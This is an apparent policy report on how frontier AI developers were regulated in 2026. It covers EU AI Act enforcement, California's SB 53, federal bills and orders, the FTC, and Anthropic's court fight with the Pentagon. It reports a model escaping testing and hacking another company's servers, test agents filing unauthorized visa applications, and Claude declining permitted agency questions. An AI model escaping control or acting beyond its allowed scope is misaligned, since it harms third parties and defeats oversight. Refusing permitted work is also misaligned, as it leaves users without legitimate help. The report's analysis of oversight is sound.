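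An authority with expertise may still not act. California, for example, has a strong financial interest in the industry. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This interest did not stop Bonta from suing OpenAI, but it could affect how severe a remedy the state seeks or whether it settles.

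### The AI Office's first requests

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a European Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they told the public. California had no clear right to such a report under its definition of a critical safety incident.

The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the office asked leading developers about security, independent testing, and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office. The Commission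 can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. ECO reports that Virkkunen said the companies had been filing incident reports, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture.

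Some press reports called this an investigation. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said in October that the Commission had opened one, but on 9 November Virkkunen described investigations only as a possible next step. Her account is probably right, since she is responsible for the policy and spoke later. No fine or order to restrict a model had been reported by that date.

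A fine over the July attack would also be legally difficult, because the AI Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market. An official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. This is sensible policy, since an exemption for laboratory work shouldn't cover an attack on someone else's servers, but its legal basis is less secure because the attack did not put the model on the market in any ordinary sense. OpenAI would have good reason to challenge a large fine based on this interpretation.

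### The first allegations under SB 53

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI had just released. In its report on the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said this was its first launch treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. It called the rating a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

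OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required models with high cybersecurity risk to have extra safeguards against behaviour such as deception and the sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy.

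Critics were unconvinced. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for working autonomously, and that in any case OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

The critics have the stronger argument about timing. If a company can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour in the report it publishes with a release, its earlier promise constrains it very little. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law, because that depends on the framework's exact wording, which no court has interpreted.

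Nolan's report describes a public accusation, not a formal complaint filed with the state. The attorney general's office told her it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. By mid-November, it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta's suit against OpenAI concerns the later attacks and was brought under other laws.

The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September, which Forlini (2026) covers in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. These concern a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May. It sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI was supposed to rate each new model from one to three in all four categories, according to *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat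 de mai multe ori legea AI*, Capital's Romanian account of Forlini's article. The Midas Project says OpenAI published no such ratings for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI denies breaking the law. It says it assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit regulatory requirements. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, the risk that the July attack made prominent.

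This allegation is easier to check than the first, since anyone can look for the ratings in OpenAI's reports. OpenAI might argue that it assigned the ratings internally and never promised to publish them in that form. Producing the twelve missing ratings would probably cost very little, so a $1 million fine could easily deter such an omission, but only if developers expected the attorney general to pursue it.

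## What binds developers at the US federal level?

Congress has not passed a statute on frontier AI safety, so no federal statute requires a developer such as OpenAI to assess catastrophic risk, publish risk ratings for its models, report an escaped agent or hold back a dangerous model. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on 2 December that states were still moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. Frontier developers must obey the federal laws that apply to other companies, such as those on fraud, copyright and exports. Congress has also passed some narrow AI laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent.

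President Trump has responded with executive orders, a voluntary accord and a task force. These measures mostly direct federal officials, and any requests to developers carry no clear penalty for not complying.

### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it covered transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification. For three years, it would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using or deploying them (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety,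 but thought its preemption was so sweeping that it would do more harm than good as written.

The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It borrows much of SB 53's structure and fixes several of its weaknesses. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer above the usual computing threshold would count as "large" if, over three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money could therefore face the full duties, which it would not face under SB 53.

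The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. One category is "loss of control" of a frontier model, which California counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack would very likely have met the bill's definition.

Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, but a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. Every large developer would need an independent compliance audit each year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The verifier would have continuing access to unredacted records and could lose its licence if it approved inadequate precautions.

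The standard for that judgement is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This goes beyond checking that a company kept its promises, but it could permit a lot of danger. If a verifier compared only expected values, a model with $500 billion in expected benefits could pass despite a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, since the expected loss would be $100 billion. The people harmed might also not be the ones who benefited.

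The secretary of commerce would gain the power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which no American official can do under the state frontier laws. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could seek a hearing and then go to court. Defying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. OpenAI takes in roughly $190 million a day at its reported $70 billion run rate, so the fine alone might not deter it, but a wilful violation would also be a crime.

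One provision may become less effective over time because the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better algorithms made smaller training runs just as dangerous.

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office cites SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts as examples of the laws the bill targets, though those states could argue that the word "new" spares existing laws. Generally applicable laws would survive, so California could continue to sue OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

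Trahan has since changed her position on preemption. On 19 November she released an outline under which federal law would set only a minimum, so states could keep stricter rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The original bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

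Other members of Congress want to rely more on liability. Sens. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act, from September 2025, would let people sue a developer that failed to take reasonable care in designing an AI system, and would leave states free to go further. Sen. Marsha Blackburn has proposed a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, but the draft her office published includes a preemption section. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), two further bills would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. These two bills are the closest to the facts of the July attack, and they would avoid the difficulty of proving that someone at the company intended a break-in.

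Some proposals are much stricter. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Rep. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

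### The order against state AI laws

An executive order directs federal officials in using powers they already have. It can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after Trump signed his order of 11 December 2025.

According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws that conflict with national policy and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that have them. That money is the part of each state's grant that doesn't go towards building networks. A state that lost it could argue that Congress never made AI policy a condition of the grant. Courts generally require such conditions to be clear when a state accepts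 the money.

The task force also needs legal grounds for a court to strike down a state law. Preemption is a weak argument against SB 53 while no federal frontier AI statute conflicts with it. The federal government could argue that the law burdens interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California rule that affected pig farmers across the country. A free speech challenge may be the bigger threat. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content, and a developer could compare SB 53's compulsory reports to those.

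The first test concerned a different sort of law, Colorado's act against "algorithmic discrimination", which covered AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case later that month. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

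Colorado then replaced its act before any court had ruled. The new law, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May, relies mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says it drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Colorado's politicians had already been trying to amend and delay the original act, so the change can't be attributed to the federal government alone.

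The administration has also put pressure on states without going to court. In February, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote it, has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce the bill.

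Other parts of the order have produced little. The Commerce Department missed its 11 March deadline for the list of state laws, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) noted that the department still hadn't published it when the Colorado case began. In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal law already displaces state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's interpretation of the law, which a judge can reject.

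Larger states kept legislating after Trump's order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois and California passed further laws in 2026. The order seems to have worked best where a state's leaders were already divided, and it has not removed any duties under the three frontier laws.

### Voluntary review and the White House Accord

The White House took AI risk more seriously after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. In June, Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary process for examining frontier models before their public release (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026)). The order can require officials to offer a review, but a developer can decline it or release its model regardless of the findings.

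A president can impose firmer duties when a statute supports them. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. It was open to dispute whether the act authorized this requirement. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, so the duty lasted less than 15 months.

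On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI, and he ordered the executive branch to adopt it the same day. The companies promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including to stop them hacking other systems;
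- an internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports.

If the companies keep these promises, the Accord could do more than SB 53 in some ways, since California doesn't require an auditor and the Accord's controls apply during training. But no court can directly enforce the Accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". The Accord says only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". A company that falsely and publicly claimed to have an independent auditor might still face a deception suit under ordinary consumer law.

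The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, because competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. Private plaintiffs have sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. An agreement among developers to pause could therefore expose them to legal trouble unless a statute permits it.

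### The Super Intelligence Force and the visa applications

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defence under secretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group has 120 days, until February 2027, to recommend how the federal government should handle AI.

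The Force soon had to deal with an incident in which AI agents that Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 incomplete applications for temporary visas through the State Department's website between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026). Clayton said the government "immediately" told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He said developers cannot blame an autonomous agent: "If your product does that, you are responsible."

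Nobody was hurt, so the incident would almost certainly have fallen below the reporting threshold in SB 53. A regulator would still want to hear about it early, because an agent that can mistakenly file forms on a government website could file thousands of them.

By 13 October, the Force had told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and remedy it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers. The Force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

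No statute obviously authorizes the directive. A presidential task force has only the powers that Congress or the Constitution has given the president and its members. The director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not regulate private companies, and the personnel office manages federal employees. Clayton later said that the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which implies that reporting was not yet mandatory. If a developer did not report an incident, the government would have to find some other law that the developer had broken by not reporting it.

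Developers may comply anyway, because they sell to federal agencies and the government's export-control order against Anthropic showed that it has other ways to hurt a company. Michael's department can write reporting duties into its contracts, and a court could enforce them. He is also building the system that labs will use to send early warnings of breaches and hacks. But this pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time. It might overlook a late report from a company it favours and penalise a rival for the same delay, whereas a statute would at least give both the same deadline.

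At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account in Bloomberg, cited by Stan.

The Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under a memo dated 13 October and announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review (2026), the task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and will write guidance on prosecutions and company compliance. It also absorbs the work of the AI task force announced in January, so the lawyers who oversee federal cases over the misuse of AI also coordinate the department's challenges to state AI laws. The memo calls for legislative proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". It gives the department no new powers over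 developers, and its requirement that prosecutors notify the task force about AI cases on request could slow some of those cases.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has the most practical federal power over developers' safety claims. The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, much like the Californian law under which the state sued OpenAI. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs.

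The FTC's main investigative tool is the civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. It can require a company to produce documents, answer written questions and give sworn testimony. Each demand must state the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply. In an inquiry into a developer's safety claims, the most useful evidence would be internal records of how it isolated and monitored its agents, which investigators could compare with its public statements.

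A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a demand for information. If the company still refuses to answer, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the company faces a penalty only if it defies that order. The FTC generally keeps the answers confidential, so an investigation could change a company's behaviour without the public learning much.

The agency can then close the case, sue or negotiate a settlement. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in *AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended its main way of recovering money for consumers. An order governing the company's future conduct is a larger threat. Such orders typically last 20 years and carry civil penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order. A similar order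 against OpenAI could require secure sandboxes and outside assessments, and another escape might then lead to large civil penalties.

It's unclear whether the current FTC wants such an order. In December 2025, it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. Ferguson now helps lead a task force that warns developers to take responsibility, while his agency argues that federal law overrides some state AI laws. An investigation gives him leverage, but how seriously companies take it will depend on whether the FTC ever brings a case.

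### One national rule or many

The industry's case for preemption is mainly about cost. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, says inconsistent definitions and duties can drive smaller services out of a state. He cites laws that require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal data they can collect to do so. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

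This complaint is fair for AI law in general but much weaker for frontier safety. The three state frontier laws use much the same definitions and impose similar duties, except that Illinois also requires audits. They apply to a handful of companies, which can afford to comply with all three. The better argument for a federal rule is that catastrophic risks cross state lines and that Washington has the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories to assess them. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle these risks. There is also a democratic objection to leaving the matter to California, because its legislature in effect sets rules for products used in every other state, and people in those states can't vote it out.

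Supporters of light regulation add that officials could slow useful work by writing detailed rules before they understand the technology. Clayton wants companies to keep the government informed without "holding people back". This would be more convincing if federal law required companies to inform the government, which it currently does not.

The states' main answer is that there is no national rule for their laws to interfere with. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quotes Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, as calling it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell states to do nothing either. The Senate showed some sympathy when it voted 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year version, warning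 that the industry would use it to challenge state laws in court. Fiefia calls three years "a lifetime in AI". GPT-4 was the leading model three years before that draft appeared.

Some state officials want federal rules as well as their own. Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate large AI models immediately, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. No state has yet enacted the most useful part of the FRONTIER Act, the power to suspend a dangerous model.

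A federal minimum like the one in Trahan's November outline would meet most of the states' objections, but it would leave industry with much of the variation between states that it wants to avoid. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one, which is easy for reporting deadlines but harder when a state law requires more audits and less disclosure.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, so at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join every Democrat. At the panel Keith covered on 1 December, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within 12 months, and EPIC's director, Alan Butler, did not expect one in that time. Schruers expected some movement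 but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

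## Does the law protect a developer that refuses its government?

In 2026 the law protected Anthropic only in part. Early in the year, the company refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The government ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and labelled the company a risk to national security. A judge in California blocked those measures within a month and later ruled them unlawful. But the government had also issued the label under a second statute, and an appeals court in Washington upheld that version. It was still keeping Anthropic out of defence contracts in late November.

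Safety statutes and consumer lawsuits test whether a government can restrain a developer, but liberal-democratic norms are supposed to restrain governments too. A developer may be one of the few parties able to object to a dangerous or oppressive use of its models before it happens. Companies are unlikely to object if officials can cripple them for doing so.

### The contract terms

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

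Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. The military terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see the department's prompts and couldn't alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems.

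In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

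Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could be justified, since the first would imply that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential to it.

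### The ban

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no business that dealt with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

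Several agencies cut off access within hours. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they stood.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Its justification was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote three days after Hegseth's announcement. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The next day, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here."

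### The ruling for Anthropic

Hegseth had relied on two statutes that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, and on 27 August she ruled against the government.

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for criticising it. To win, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing even without the speech.

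Lin thought the evidence of retaliation was clear. The department had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years, praised Claude and given the company a top-secret clearance. She found no sign that anyone had raised a supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for treating the company as a greater risk.

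Lin also found that Hegseth had misused the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, not open argument over a contract. The government had by then backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. She held that the government had also violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them.

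Anthropic won only in part, because Lin rejected its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the department free to stop buying Claude by lawful means. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not give a yes or no answer when asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

### The ruling against Anthropic

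The second statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard that challenge and on 8 April refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

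According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the 2018 act covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage or manipulate a product or introduce unwanted functions. Because of this difference in wording, the majority held that the government didn't need to show malice. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the act requires the same kind of malicious intent that the other statute requires, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

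The majority found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe explains that the majority relied on two episodes, one in which Claude declined to help researchers at one agency with some questions, and another in which Anthropic said that its terms ruled out a possible military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

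This evidence is thin. According to Lin, the refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The operation became an issue when an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it, but Amodei told the department before the ban that the company had no objection. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that is true of every frontier model. By that reasoning, the department could exclude almost any AI supplier it distrusted.

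The two courts also disagreed about motive, though they considered much the same events. The D.C. Circuit concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term prompted the designation and that the company's public advocacy played no part. Lin's view is more convincing for the announcements of 27 February, which attacked the company's opinions and reached far beyond defence work. The narrower exclusion is easier to defend, because a military that can't get the terms it wants has an ordinary reason to keep a product out of its systems, including when the product arrives through subcontractors.

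The majority's ruling on procedure may matter more to the next company. Mondaq reports that the department did not follow the steps the act requires before excluding a supplier, and that the court called this a harmless error. Congress wrote those steps so that a supplier could answer an accusation before losing business over it. Officials have little reason to follow them if skipping them has no consequence.

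### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

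For now, Lin's injunction protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies, but the second designation still applies to defence procurement. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat that designation as an active requirement. It also warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

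Anthropic has survived this comfortably. It listed its shares on 19 November at a valuation a CNBC interviewer put at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The next day, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might not have lasted the 27 days between Trump's order and Lin's first injunction, and would probably have accepted the department's terms.

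### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth said that the president and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military, and Congress can outlaw a weapon or refuse to fund it, but voters cannot remove Amodei. A company with the best model could also gain real influence over foreign policy, and other executives may have worse judgement than Amodei. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships.

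Michael also objected that a commander under attack could hardly wait for Anthropic to grant an exception to one of its limits. He said that, at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get one. On CNBC, he said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader set of restrictions than the two limits Lin described.

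Amodei agreed that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. His case was partly about reliability. A manufacturer may know better than its customer when a product will fail, and a failure in an autonomous weapon could kill the wrong people. He also argued that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values instead of defending them. Elections are a weak check on secret surveillance because voters don't know it is happening.

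The government's argument is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should have to drop it for unrelated work. The government's conduct also makes the alleged danger hard to believe. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

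### The terms other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Musk's xAI had agreed in February to let the military use its models on classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic.

The contract extracts that OpenAI published let the department use the models for all lawful purposes, but bar it from using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract held the department to the rules in place at signing, even if they later changed, and that the company would keep control of its safety filters. Amodei told his staff the arrangement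 was "safety theater".

After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a clause in early March barring the department from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data it has bought. The word "intentionally" leaves some room for argument, and outsiders can't check what happens on a classified network. But the clause is close to one of the limits the department had told Anthropic to drop. Since the department accepted this limit from OpenAI, it is hard to see why a similar one made Anthropic a threat to national security.

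### What agencies may do with bought data

The disagreement over surveillance depended on what "lawful" meant. The day before the deadline, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it. But no federal statute defines mass surveillance, and agencies can lawfully gather a great deal of information about Americans without a warrant.

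The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. But in the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people generally lose this protection for records they give to a business, such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court made an exception, ruling that police need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. It didn't decide whether an agency needs a warrant to buy similar data from a broker, who may have collected it from weather or shopping apps.

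Agencies have generally assumed that they don't need a warrant to buy data about Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchased data, and that it had approved searches of Americans' location data five times in two and a half years. The Defense Department's intelligence rules count information that the public can buy as "publicly available". The National Security Agency has acknowledged buying records of Americans' internet traffic. Intelligence agencies also collect foreign communications in bulk overseas, and inevitably collect some messages to and from Americans in the process.

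An agency needs an authorised purpose, internal rules limit how long it can keep information about Americans, and the Privacy Act restricts records of how people exercise First Amendment rights. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying much of this data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

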